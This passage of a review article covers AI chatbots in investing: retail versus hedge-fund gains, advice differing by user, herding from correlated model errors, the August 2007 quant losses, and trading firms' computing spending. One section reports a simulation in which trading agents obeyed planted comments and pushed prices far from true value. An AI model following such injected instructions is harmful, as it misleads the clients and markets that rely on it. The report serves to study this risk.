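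This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues, who concluded that there is less informed trading when ChatGPT is unavailable. The studies may differ because they measure different things. The outage study measures what current ChatGPT users add to informed trading on a particular afternoon, when other investors may not have read the news yet. A comparison over several years also captures the spread of ChatGPT to more people, which reduces each user's advantage. But a before-and-after comparison is more easily distorted by other events, such as the large moves in interest rates and share prices after 2022.

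Martin isn't sure that the narrowing will last, because professionals are developing better tools too.

### What hedge funds gained

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that AI helped some professionals much more than others. Hedge funds don't report whether they use ChatGPT, so the researchers inferred it from the funds' trades. They had ChatGPT read transcripts of earnings calls and answer questions about each company's plans, such as whether it expected to hire more people. They then measured how much better they could explain a fund's quarterly trades with these answers and ordinary financial data than with the financial data alone. The greater the improvement, the more the fund seemed to rely on AI.

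After ChatGPT's release, hedge fund companies at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned 3 to 5 percentage points more alpha a year than those at the 25th. The benefit was smaller when ChatGPT had more outages, which suggests that AI caused at least some of it. The size of the gain is less certain, since Lin, who worked on the outage study, cites a figure of 2 to 4 percent, apparently from a later version of the same research.

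Even the lower figure would be a large advantage, but not everyone in the industry gained it. Large and actively trading hedge fund companies gained, but small and passive ones did not, and neither did other investment companies, including those that manage ordinary people's mutual funds. Hedge funds that employed people with AI skills gained far more than those that didn't. Sheng and colleagues conclude that a tool open to everybody may still widen the gap between investors, because using it well takes data and expertise.

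The method can mistake a fund whose own analysts read the transcripts carefully for one that relies on ChatGPT, because both would reach many of the same conclusions. The researchers tried to allow for this by applying their test to years before ChatGPT existed, when it wrongly identified only about 2 percent of funds as users. But they also estimate that 19 percent of hedge funds adopted generative AI in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30 of that year. Any fund that used the technology earlier must have done so through OpenAI's programming interface, which most amateurs couldn't have used. The early gains may therefore reflect earlier access as well as greater skill with a shared tool.

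The results for hedge funds and retail investors are compatible. Amateurs may have caught up with what professionals could do with transcripts in 2021, while the best-equipped professionals moved on to something better. Alpha depends on the remaining difference between the two groups.

### How much the user's skill matters

Experiments can show whether equally good AI tools help novice and experienced investors by the same amount. For a December 2024 paper, *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality*, Alex Kim and four colleagues gave people material from the earnings calls of 200 companies, with the names removed. Some got the raw transcript. Others got a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, written either for readers with little financial knowledge or for readers who had studied finance and owned shares. Participants predicted whether each company's earnings would rise and divided an imaginary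 $1,000 between two similar companies and cash.

LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that summaries suited to the reader's level improved the accuracy of earnings forecasts by 18 percent for sophisticated participants and 7 percent for the rest. The gap between the two groups grew. If both had started out equally accurate, the summaries would have left the sophisticated group about 10 percent ahead. People who used the summaries also earned higher returns on their imaginary money than people who didn't, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by MIT News. These returns exclude trading costs, and participants read about two anonymous companies, which is much easier than choosing among thousands of real ones.

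The experiment gave people a finished summary, but in practice users also have to know what to ask. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, tested how much this matters in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index on how well their shares would do over the next month. They then tracked a portfolio that bought shares in the five highest-scoring companies and sold short those of the five lowest-scoring.

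They used the chatbots in three ways. The first was a simple request that a casual investor might make. The second specified which financial measures to use and how much weight to give each. The third began the same way as the second, but a researcher then checked the answers and had the chatbot correct its mistakes. The table shows the averages for the four chatbots.

| How the researchers used the chatbots | Monthly return above the index | Correct predictions of whether a share would beat the index |
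|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions and expert corrections | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from the simple request was not statistically different from zero. In a separate test, *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) found that AI mostly recommended companies getting a lot of media attention, and that the resulting portfolios had no significant alpha. So someone who simply asks a chatbot for stock tips probably earns no more on average than someone who buys an index fund, while taking more risk.

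The Spanish researchers used their expertise to correct the chatbots' mistakes. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, to evaluate the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus. Others treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although they had been instructed to treat it as a good one. The explanations still sounded convincing, so a novice would have had little reason to doubt them. These errors became less common over the ten months as developers released better models, but did not disappear.

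Even a skilled user could not count on an extra 3 percent a month, which would compound to more than 40 percent a year. The test covered only ten months and 35 companies. The supervised conversations could also run past the first trading day of the month, while the portfolios' returns counted from that day. And the chatbots' predictions were about equally accurate with all three methods. Out of 350 predictions with each method, the chatbots averaged about 194 correct with the simple request, 203 with detailed instructions and 200 with expert corrections. The large differences in returns therefore came mainly from the few shares with the highest and lowest scores, where luck matters more.

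The same test also suggests how novices might catch up. With ChatGPT and Perplexity, the supervised method beat the simple request by about 3.4 percentage points a month. The researchers then had the chatbots score each company from its recent regulatory filings, and averaged this score with the original one. The difference between the two methods fell to about 1.1 points, mostly because the simple request did better. The gap narrowed partly because the researchers averaged the same filing-based score into both methods. But if a chatbot looked up the filings by itself, as it could, a novice would get much of this benefit without having to know about them.

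### Whether everyone gets the same advice

Most people don't need to pick shares, so the more important question may be whether chatbots give everyone equally good advice about saving and index funds. Choukhmane and colleagues asked survey respondents to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people who follow a chatbot's advice every year from age 22. For each year, the simulation took a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, updated the numbers in it and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.

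The advice was mostly sensible. It recommended diversified funds, an emergency reserve and, after about age 45, a gradual move out of shares. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and the average respondent had about 30 percent of their savings in them. The simulated people who followed the advice all ended up owning shares, and held about 65 percent of their savings in them on average. If shares beat safe investments by 5 percentage points a year, holding another 35 percent of savings in shares would raise the expected return by 1.75 points, as compensation for taking more risk.

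That increase would take many years because the chatbot mainly advised people on where to put new savings and seldom told them to move what they already had. A single round of advice raised the average shareholding by only about 5 percentage points. The advice also had flaws that might reduce people's comfort rather than their returns. The chatbot told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending roughly in line with their income, even when they had plenty of savings.

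To test whether the advice varied with the user, the researchers reran the simulation using messages from one group at a time. They kept everything else the same, including the simulated people's wages and luck.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Difference in wealth at age 60 | Difference in average share of savings held in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | −4.1% | −1.6 points |
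| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | −5.7% | −0.4 points |
| Women, compared with men | −4.1% | −2.9 points |

These gaps amount to between $46,000 and $100,000 by age 60, but they imply only small differences in returns. The largest difference in shareholdings is between women and men. If shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than safer assets, that difference changes expected returns by only about 0.15 percentage points a year. The gap between people with and without AI experience came almost entirely from advice to save less, which reduces wealth but not the rate of return. This evidence suggests that getting people to follow a chatbot's advice would do far more to equalize returns than giving everyone identical advice.

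Most of the variation came from what people wrote. People with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation and so got less personal advice, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where de Silva works. Women mentioned groceries and loans more often, and men mentioned portfolios and crypto. But the chatbot also responded to the user's stated sex. The researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex. In a single round of advice, messages written by women led to a share of diversified stock funds 0.96 percentage points lower than messages written by men, regardless of the label. The female label lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. Labels stating the user's race made almost no difference.

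A chatbot that ignored the user's sex would therefore remove only about a third of this gap. To remove more, it would have to ask about whatever the user had left out. Choukhmane and colleagues tried a more complete message, which gave the person's full financial position and asked for professional advice. The answers relied less on rules of thumb and handled job losses better, though they still didn't tell people to rebalance. A chatbot connected to the user's accounts could fill in most of this message itself.

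*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), an audit of financial advice in India, found larger differences in tone. In one case, the model advised a man to save at least 10 percent of his income and a woman to save a small amount each month, "even if it is just Rs. 100" (little more than a dollar). In another, it told the man to keep six months of expenses in an emergency fund and the woman at least three. These are individual examples, so they don't show how much less money Indian women would end up with.

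Some differences in advice are appropriate. In the American simulation, messages that mentioned financial hardship led to a recommended saving rate about 10 percentage points lower and a slightly lower share of stocks. Advice is equal in a useful sense when two people in the same situation get the same recommendation. Chatbots often give them different ones for reasons unrelated to who is asking. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same message five times, the recommended share of stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, several times the effect of the user's sex. These random differences partly cancel out for someone who asks every year, but a consistent difference between men and women does not.

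The choice of chatbot matters too. Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini gave several chatbots the same household scenarios, and Quartz (2026) reports that the recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. Holding the extra $18,000 in cash instead of shares would cost a household about $900 a year in expected returns. Most people have no way of knowing which answer is better for them.

### Similar trades, different returns

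None of this research shows that chatbots have made households' returns more equal. Martin's team found that retail investors had begun to trade in the same direction as short sellers, but two people can make the same trade and earn very different returns. Suppose an earnings call reveals that a company's shares, now trading at $100, are worth $104. A fund with automated software buys at $100 and makes 4 percent. An amateur asks a chatbot about the call that evening, buys the next morning at $103 and makes about 1 percent, or nothing if her trading costs are 1 percent.

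Trades around earnings calls are also only a small part of most people's finances. Someone may improve her stock picking with ChatGPT while most of her savings stay in a bank account that pays no interest. To measure the effect on her overall return, researchers would need records of everything she owns, like those the Norwegian and Swedish tax authorities collected, and the date she started using a chatbot.

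People also have to act on the advice, and Choukhmane and colleagues only simulated what would happen if they did. There is some evidence that real people respond. Damm, Bauer, Hett and Pelizzon (May 2026) compared chatbots with search engines in an online experiment. According to their paper's title, as given in LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, chatbots bring more people into the stock market but also strengthen their tendency to look for confirmation of what they already believe.

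The closest thing to a direct measurement is a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman, summarized by Choukhmane and colleagues, of records from an AI-powered investment advisor. Customers did act on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took. Intervening may not have caused the worse returns, because people may step in after their investments have done badly. But if it did, customers with the same AI advisor would earn unequal returns depending on how often they overrode it.

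## What happens when many investors follow similar models

A human advisor who recommends the wrong share to one client has almost no effect on its price, but an AI advisor that makes the same mistake with ten million clients could move the price a long way. Those clients would then be trading at prices that their own orders had made worse. Economists call it herding when many investors trade in the same direction at the same time. How much herding universal AI advice would cause depends mainly on how similar the advisors are. Herding matters for equality because the investors involved don't all get the same price.

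### From shared data to shared losses

AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, suggests this is one reason models from different companies make similar mistakes. It also mentions their similar designs and the common practice of training models to give answers that people rate highly.

Suppose several models have learned from all this text to overrate companies with exciting products. They recommend the same shares, their clients' orders reach the market together, and the price rises. Models that treat a rising price as a good sign then recommend the shares to more people. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes how similar models can also drive prices down. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if a price falls to a chosen level. If the models choose similar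 levels, the first few sales push the price down far enough to trigger more.

Models can also pick up the same error from something they have all just read. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) studied this using reports by professional analysts, who are notoriously optimistic. Of the 8,868 reports they collected, 72 percent rated the company "bullish" and only 0.3 percent "bearish". They gave the reports to language models and asked for the models' own ratings. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 95 percent of the time when the report included its opening sentence, which stated the analyst's rating, and 87 percent of the time when Hu and Zhao deleted that sentence. Most of the agreement remained without it, presumably because an analyst who likes a company writes the whole report favorably. When the sentence was included, the models' ratings matched how the shares later performed about a third of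 the time, roughly what guessing among three options would achieve.

### How many opinions a million advisors are worth

If advisors make independent mistakes, some will overrate a share while others underrate it, and the mistakes will mostly cancel out. Correlated errors, which go in the same direction at the same time, don't cancel.

Suppose that n advisors each estimate what a share is worth, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the correlation between any two advisors' errors is ρ. The sum of the errors has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², so the variance of the average error is

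[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The advisors are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A million advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent advisors (1,000,000 / 100,000.9). Adding more advisors hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is ten.

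| Number of advisors | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 | 1.04 |

If each advisor's estimate has a standard deviation of $10, the average of a million independent estimates is typically off by about one cent. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the average is typically off by $3.16. These figures give every advisor the same weight, so they understate the error if most people use the same two or three chatbots.

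### How alike the models are

The largest study of shared mistakes among language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers general knowledge rather than finance. It compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

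Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because exam questions often include one tempting wrong answer that people also choose. It's more worrying that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, better AI advisors will make fewer mistakes, but a second advisor will be more likely to share the ones that remain.

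Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Taken at face value, this would mean that any number of such models together are worth less than one and a half independent forecasters, but the correlations mix shared mistakes with bad luck. Any two sensible forecasters would have correlated errors, because nobody can foresee everything. For example, if two people put every event at 50 percent, their errors are always identical, although neither has a bias.

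Copies of a single model are very alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model traded forecasts in a market and together had the predictive value of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy working alone, a difference within the margin of error.

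The best evidence about actual share recommendations comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which reports the recommendations that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made in one person's trading system between February and November 2026. They covered 24 large American companies, mostly in technology. There were 189 cases in which each model gave a buy or sell recommendation on the same share on the same day. All three recommended buying in 97.0 percent of these cases in calm markets, and in 95.6 percent when the market had fallen over the previous month. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent advisors. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, about the same as one model alone, while a majority vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

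These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Zhang left out days when any of the three recommended holding a share or made no call. That excluded most of DeepSeek's 205 sell calls, which made up more than a quarter of its total, a much higher share than for the other two. The error correlation also adds little to the first finding, because three models that all say "buy" must all be right or all be wrong. The shortage of sell calls wasn't peculiar to AI either, since only 3 of the 833 calls Zhang made by hand were sells.

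Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, ran a more controlled test of similarity by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each model's trading that responded to a share being cheap or expensive. The remaining trading, which responded to things like recent price trends and analysts' opinions, was more alike among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Combining any number of traders based on these models would reduce the variance of this remaining trading by only about half, roughly as much as combining two independent traders. Seven models yield just 21 overlapping pairs, so this would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found in a much larger sample.

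### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Similar models can sometimes help markets. If the models all value a share correctly, their clients' orders push its price toward that value faster than orders from investors who disagreed would.

Ross and colleagues simulated both cases. They created a market for one share whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. The more they replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI agents, the closer the price stayed to the true value. They then showed every agent the same eight comments, all claiming that the agents' estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI agents trading, the price was then five to seven times further from the true value than when everyone traded at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the simulation, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of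 the time.

The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. A real advisor would have other sources to check, and someone in a real market would profit from buying the underpriced share. But an advisor that reads the news for a client will sometimes read planted stories, and the simulation suggests that hiring more advisors who read the same stories would not protect the client.

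Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Earlier research used ChatGPT outages to show that chatbots increase trading. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 to test whether chatbots also make amateurs trade alike. Share prices moved together less when ChatGPT was down. The single pattern that best described movements across the market accounted for 17 percent of the variation at normal times and 11 percent during outages. Volatility from market-wide movements fell by 27.5 percent, and company-specific volatility fell by 12.1 percent.

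He concludes that ChatGPT turns scattered individual mistakes into a shared one, which investors can't avoid by diversifying. But it is hard to believe that losing about 6 percent of retail trading removed more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. The study covers more than 2,000 shares, but all of them are subject to the same market-wide movements, so there are effectively only 21 observations of those movements. The most direct sign of herding, a lopsided balance between retail buying and selling, was also no more common when ChatGPT was working.

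When amateurs sold a share heavily, its price tended to keep falling for about 15 minutes and then recover within three to five days, so on average they would have done better to wait. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that ChatGPT contributes to it, though the statistical evidence for the difference is mostly weak. Prices didn't reverse in the same way after heavy buying.

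He also found that each trade moved prices about 15 percent less during outages. Cheng and colleagues found the same thing and took it as a sign that ChatGPT makes investors better informed. He instead argues that retail investors usually steady prices by buying shares that have just fallen and selling ones that have just risen, but do less of this when a chatbot directs everyone's attention to the same news. Both explanations could be true, for different investors. Neither study had data on what people asked ChatGPT, so choosing between the explanations is partly guesswork.

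Jiawei Wang's paper *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* combines the two effects in one model. When a few investors adopt AI, their trades carry more information and prices become more accurate. As more investors adopt it, their errors become correlated, and eventually the harm from this outweighs the benefit of better information. Market efficiency rises and then falls as adoption grows. Wang finds the same pattern in the data. After ChatGPT's launch, the shares most exposed to it saw the largest gains in efficiency, which peaked after about ten and a half months, in the autumn of 2023.

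That timing may be a coincidence, since many other things affected share prices in 2023. If the decline is real, it started when far fewer people used chatbots for investing than do now. But Wang also reports that retail investors' trading profits improved relative to institutions'. Correlated errors can make prices worse for everyone even while AI narrows the gap between amateurs and professionals, at least for a while.

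None of these studies observed AI agents trading real money on their own. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey published in November, researchers have ways to measure herding, but none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to live trading by AI agents.

### August 2007

The clearest example of similar models selling together came in the second week of August 2007, when some of the world's most successful hedge funds suddenly lost huge amounts of money. They were "quant" funds, which choose shares by computer model. Most bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, to make money whether the market rose or fell. Their losses became severe on August 7 and 8, while the S&P 500 was rising.

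Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they calculated how a simple strategy of the same type would have performed. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. It makes money when those differences reverse. In 2006, its daily return typically varied by about half a percentage point.

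| Day in August 2007 | Return on the test strategy |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% |
| Whole week | −0.43% |

Khandani and Lo think that one large fund started it by selling its shares in a hurry, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgages and needed cash. Its sales pushed down the prices of those shares. Other funds' models had led them to buy many of the same shares, so those funds lost money as well, and some sold to limit their losses. That pushed prices down further and caused more selling. By Friday the selling had ended, and most of the price changes reversed.

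In a sequel, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to investigate why prices had moved so far. They concluded that some funds had been quietly selling since July, and that firms that normally buy from anyone who needs to sell quickly began to pull back on August 8. They stress that their evidence is all indirect and that their guesses may be wrong.

Competition had made the funds more fragile. In 1995, before trading costs, the test strategy earned an average of 1.38 percent a day. By 2007, after many more funds had started using similar methods, it earned 0.13 percent. Funds borrowed more and more to keep their returns high, and the borrowing multiplied their losses.

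Suppose three funds used the same model, held the same portfolio on Monday morning, and had each borrowed enough to hold positions worth four times their own capital. Ignoring compounding and interest, each would have been down 25.4 percent by Thursday evening. A fund that kept all its positions would have ended the week down only 1.7 percent because of Friday's rebound. A fund that sold half its positions on Thursday evening would have ended the week down 13.6 percent, and one that sold everything would have ended it down 25.4 percent.

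The real funds' results varied widely too. Newspapers reported that one Renaissance Technologies fund had lost 8.7 percent so far that month, a Highbridge fund 18 percent, and a Goldman Sachs fund more than 30 percent in a week. The funds' portfolios weren't identical, and they had probably borrowed different amounts. But some of the difference must have come from when they sold, since a fund that sold on Thursday missed a rebound that others got.

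### What regulators are worried about

Regulators fear something similar on a larger scale. *Financial Stability in Focus*, an April 2025 Bank of England report on AI, says AI could make markets more efficient. But it warns that firms using advanced AI could take "increasingly correlated positions" and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the original shock. The International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, both raised the risk of herding in 2024, according to He. Ross and colleagues raise the concern that similar models will make firms behave more alike, citing a December 2025 report on AI by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system.

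So far these are mostly warnings about what might happen. In April 2026 the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was simulating how AI could threaten the financial system, including through herding, and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. It was replying to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

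In July, the Bank of England said that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly since the previous December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank wasn't discussing AI, but its finding is relevant because borrowing forced many funds to sell in 2007. An ordinary saver who owns shares outright can keep them through a bad week.

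### What might limit herding

Investors can herd even when each gets advice suited to them, because prices respond to changes in what people hold. If an AI advisor's forecast for shares worsens and it tells a retiree to cut her shareholding from 40 percent of her savings to 30, and a 25-year-old to cut his from 90 percent to 80, both will sell.

People can also give their advisors different goals. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) instructed agents in a simulated stock market to act as different types of investor, such as those who look for cheap shares or follow trends. The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. AI advisors could therefore be as varied as their instructions. But most savers would presumably ask for much the same thing, a good return without too much risk. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models might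 respond to events in similar ways.

Competition between AI companies may help more. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading models read news headlines and predict share returns. The models' predictions differed substantially, and the differences seemed to come from how each model reasoned about cause and effect rather than from random noise. The CFA Institute also expects models with different designs to sometimes reach different conclusions from the same public information.

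This is hard to reconcile with three models recommending "buy" 97 percent of the time. Part of the explanation may be that a buy recommendation leaves out a lot of information, such as the size of the expected gain. One model may forecast a 1 percent gain for a share and another 8 percent, and both will recommend buying it. If clients have limited money and buy only the shares their model ranks highest, clients of different models will end up with different portfolios. If they buy every share their model recommends, their portfolios will be similar. Disagreement between models also offers less protection against a widely shared false story, since every model has it in its input.

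Another reassuring result is that AI agents herded less than people did in experiments by Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists. The experiments tested for the kind of herding in which people copy others because they assume the others know something. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that the agents relied mostly on their own information, but that instructions to maximize profit could still lead them to herd. Many investors would give their agents that instruction. Even without copying one another, models can give the same bad advice if they learned from the same material. Zhang found that models agreed even when questioned separately.

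Investors who bet against the crowd are probably the strongest check on herding. When a herd pushes a $100 share to $110, an investor who recognizes that the price is too high can sell at $110 and buy the share back later for less. This trade is more profitable when the herd is more predictable, but it takes enough money and patience to withstand losses along the way. The strategy that Khandani and Lo tested was itself a bet on prices bouncing back. Someone who adopted it on Wednesday morning, after Tuesday's loss had made it look attractive, would have lost 5.7 percent by Thursday evening. The loss would have been several times that with borrowed money, and the investor might have had to give up the day before the strategy paid off.

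The standard advice to buy and hold an index fund causes little of this herding. Millions of people may follow it, but they have no stop-loss orders and no reason to hurry, and their purchases don't favor one company over another. An AI advisor that kept its clients calm in a crash would reduce herding. The danger comes from advisors that pick shares or try to time the market.

### Why members of a herd earn different returns

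If everyone held the same investments, they would all earn the same return, but it might be terrible. Zhang calculated the result of buying $500,000 worth of a share every time a model's answer was "buy" and never selling. By late November 2026, after a sharp fall in technology shares, someone who followed Claude would have lost 11.7 percent of the money invested, someone who followed DeepSeek 11.4 percent and someone who followed Gemini 7.3 percent. If poorer people follow such shared advice while richer people hold other investments, a mistake common to all the models will widen the gap between rich and poor, even though it makes the poor more equal to one another.

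Identical trades don't even guarantee equal returns, because later orders get worse prices. When many investors trade together, their own orders move the price, even without any news about the company. Suppose an AI advisor tells ten clients to buy one share each in a small company. The current owners will sell one share for $100, the next for $101, and so on up to $109. A week later, the advisor tells all ten clients to sell. The previous owners buy the shares back at the same prices, paying $109 for the first and $100 for the last. If the clients sell in the same sequence they bought, their returns are as follows.

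| Place in line | Bought at | Sold at | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $109 | +9.0% |
| Fourth | $103 | $106 | +2.9% |
| Seventh | $106 | $103 | −2.8% |
| Tenth | $109 | $100 | −8.3% |

All ten clients got the same advice and followed it, and nothing about the company changed. They paid $1,045 in total and got $1,045 back, so as a group they made nothing. The first five gained what the last five lost. With trading costs, the group would have lost money.

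If the same clients always trade first, for instance because they pay for a faster service, they will keep earning more than the others from identical advice. If chance decides the order each time, every client has the same expected return, and the differences will mostly average out over hundreds of trades.

An advisor could prevent this by pooling its clients' orders and charging everyone the average price, which is $104.50 in the example. Mutual funds already do this for people who invest on the same day. But pooling can't protect one advisor's clients from another advisor's faster clients.

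Large investors also have a disadvantage here because their orders alone can move prices, unlike an ordinary saver's. A client who wanted all ten shares would have paid an average of $104.50 even if she had been first in line, while a client who wanted only one could have bought it for $100.

Trading after everyone else does much less harm to people who seldom trade. Someone who buys last at $109 and keeps the share for 20 years earns about 0.4 percentage points a year less than someone who bought first at $100. But an investor who buys last and sells last every week will soon have very little money left.

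## What computing power and private data still buy

A free AI advisor can give everyone good general advice, but a rich investor can pay for things it lacks. She can buy more computing power, so her model can read more documents and test more ideas. She can also pay for a stronger model, get a new one before the public does, buy data that few other people have, or send her orders to the exchange over a faster connection. Whether any of this raises her return depends on how much money she can spread the cost over and how many other investors buy the same thing.

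### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose a research team with its own computers and data costs $20 million a year. That is 20 percent of the assets of a $100 million fund, far more than better research could plausibly earn back. It is 0.04 percent of the assets of a $50 billion fund, about what a cheap index fund charges.

Being large isn't enough, though, because if a fund puts too much money into a good trading idea, its own orders move the price against it. The table assumes that the research adds 5 percentage points a year to the return on the first $2 billion and nothing on the rest.

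| Size of the fund | Cost of research | Gain from research | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 5% | −15% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 5% | +4% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 1% | +0.8% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.2% | +0.16% |

In this example, research benefits investors in the $2 billion fund the most. If the fund grew to $50 billion, it would still earn only $100 million a year from its research, so a manager with a good idea has a reason to turn new clients away.

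The same limit applies to a million savers with $10,000 each who share an AI advisor. The research would cost each of them $20 a year and earn each of them only $100, or 1 percent of their savings, because the idea still earns $100 million in total.

### What trading firms are buying

The biggest trading firms now spend far more than $20 million. *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray, October 2026) says Jane Street has signed two cloud computing contracts reportedly worth $19 billion together. Jane Street also claims to have tens of thousands of high-end AI chips (GPUs), and the British firm XTX Markets claims more than 25,000. *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds* (Butcher, November) cites a Bloomberg report that Hudson River Trading was spending $1 billion on AI. Part of that is for a data center in a Norwegian mine.

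Jane Street can afford the two contracts, which together cost less than half of its 2025 trading revenue. That revenue was $39.6 billion, according to Yang (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The firm hopes to increase its computing power tenfold.

Butcher (2026), in *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise amidst questions over hedge funds' strategies*, reports that Jane Street, XTX, Jump Trading and QRT have data centers for their own use, but that big hedge funds don't appear to be building any yet. The chief executive of the trading firm Optiver says renting is much more expensive than owning, and an engineer told Butcher that AI companies such as Anthropic are crowding financial firms out of the market for chips.

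If computing is scarce, being able to pay for it may not be enough to secure it. Bobby Jain, who founded the hedge fund Jain Global, decided to return his outside investors' money and work only for Millennium, a much larger fund. He said Millennium's computing power was a major reason, and that the biggest suppliers would want to serve their biggest customers.

This spending shows only that the firms expect computing power to be profitable. The firms that spend the most were already earning the most, and they may be buying chips partly because their rivals are. Better evidence comes from the hedge funds that relied most on generative AI, which gained several percentage points of alpha a year while most other investors gained none.

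### Stronger models and earlier access

Trading firms use much of this computing to train models that nobody else can use. Hudson River Trading, which handles about 10 percent of US stock trading, has trained its models on more than 100 terabytes of market data, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Marc Khoury, a researcher at the firm, said in 2025 that the models' predictions improved as the firm added data, much as language models improve with more text.

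An ordinary AI advisor may not be a good substitute for such a model. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, whose work Chicago Booth describes, found that forecasting models trained on data such as weather and electricity use did poorly when applied to shares. Models with the same design did much better when trained from scratch on 2 billion daily returns from 94 countries. The project took about 50,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. That is too much for nearly any individual but trivial for a large fund.

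But an older method, which combines many simple decision trees and needs less computing power, returned about 47 percent a year in the main comparison, while the best of the new models returned 37 percent. Real investors are unlikely to earn nearly that much, because trading costs and competitors would reduce the profits. Still, the comparison suggests that the investor with the most computing power won't always have the best predictions. More training data and careful tuning improved the new models further.

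Early access to an AI model matters as well as its quality. AI developers have each new model before their customers do, and they could invest with it or let a favored client use it first. Any hedge funds that used generative AI before ChatGPT's release may have benefited from a head start. The value of early access depends on how much others gain when they catch up and how much of the profit is left by then.

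### Why the next upgrade is worth less

When many investors run strong models, their trades push prices toward what the models have worked out. Someone who then buys the same model learns less from it that the price doesn't already reflect. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, expresses this as a formula. In Shimao's model, all investors can read the same public records, and each also has a private clue about what an asset will pay. A stronger AI has no secret data. It just gets more out of the public records. For an investor who trades optimally, the benefit of more computing is

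value of extra computing = (1/γ) × I(payoff; M | p, s, F)

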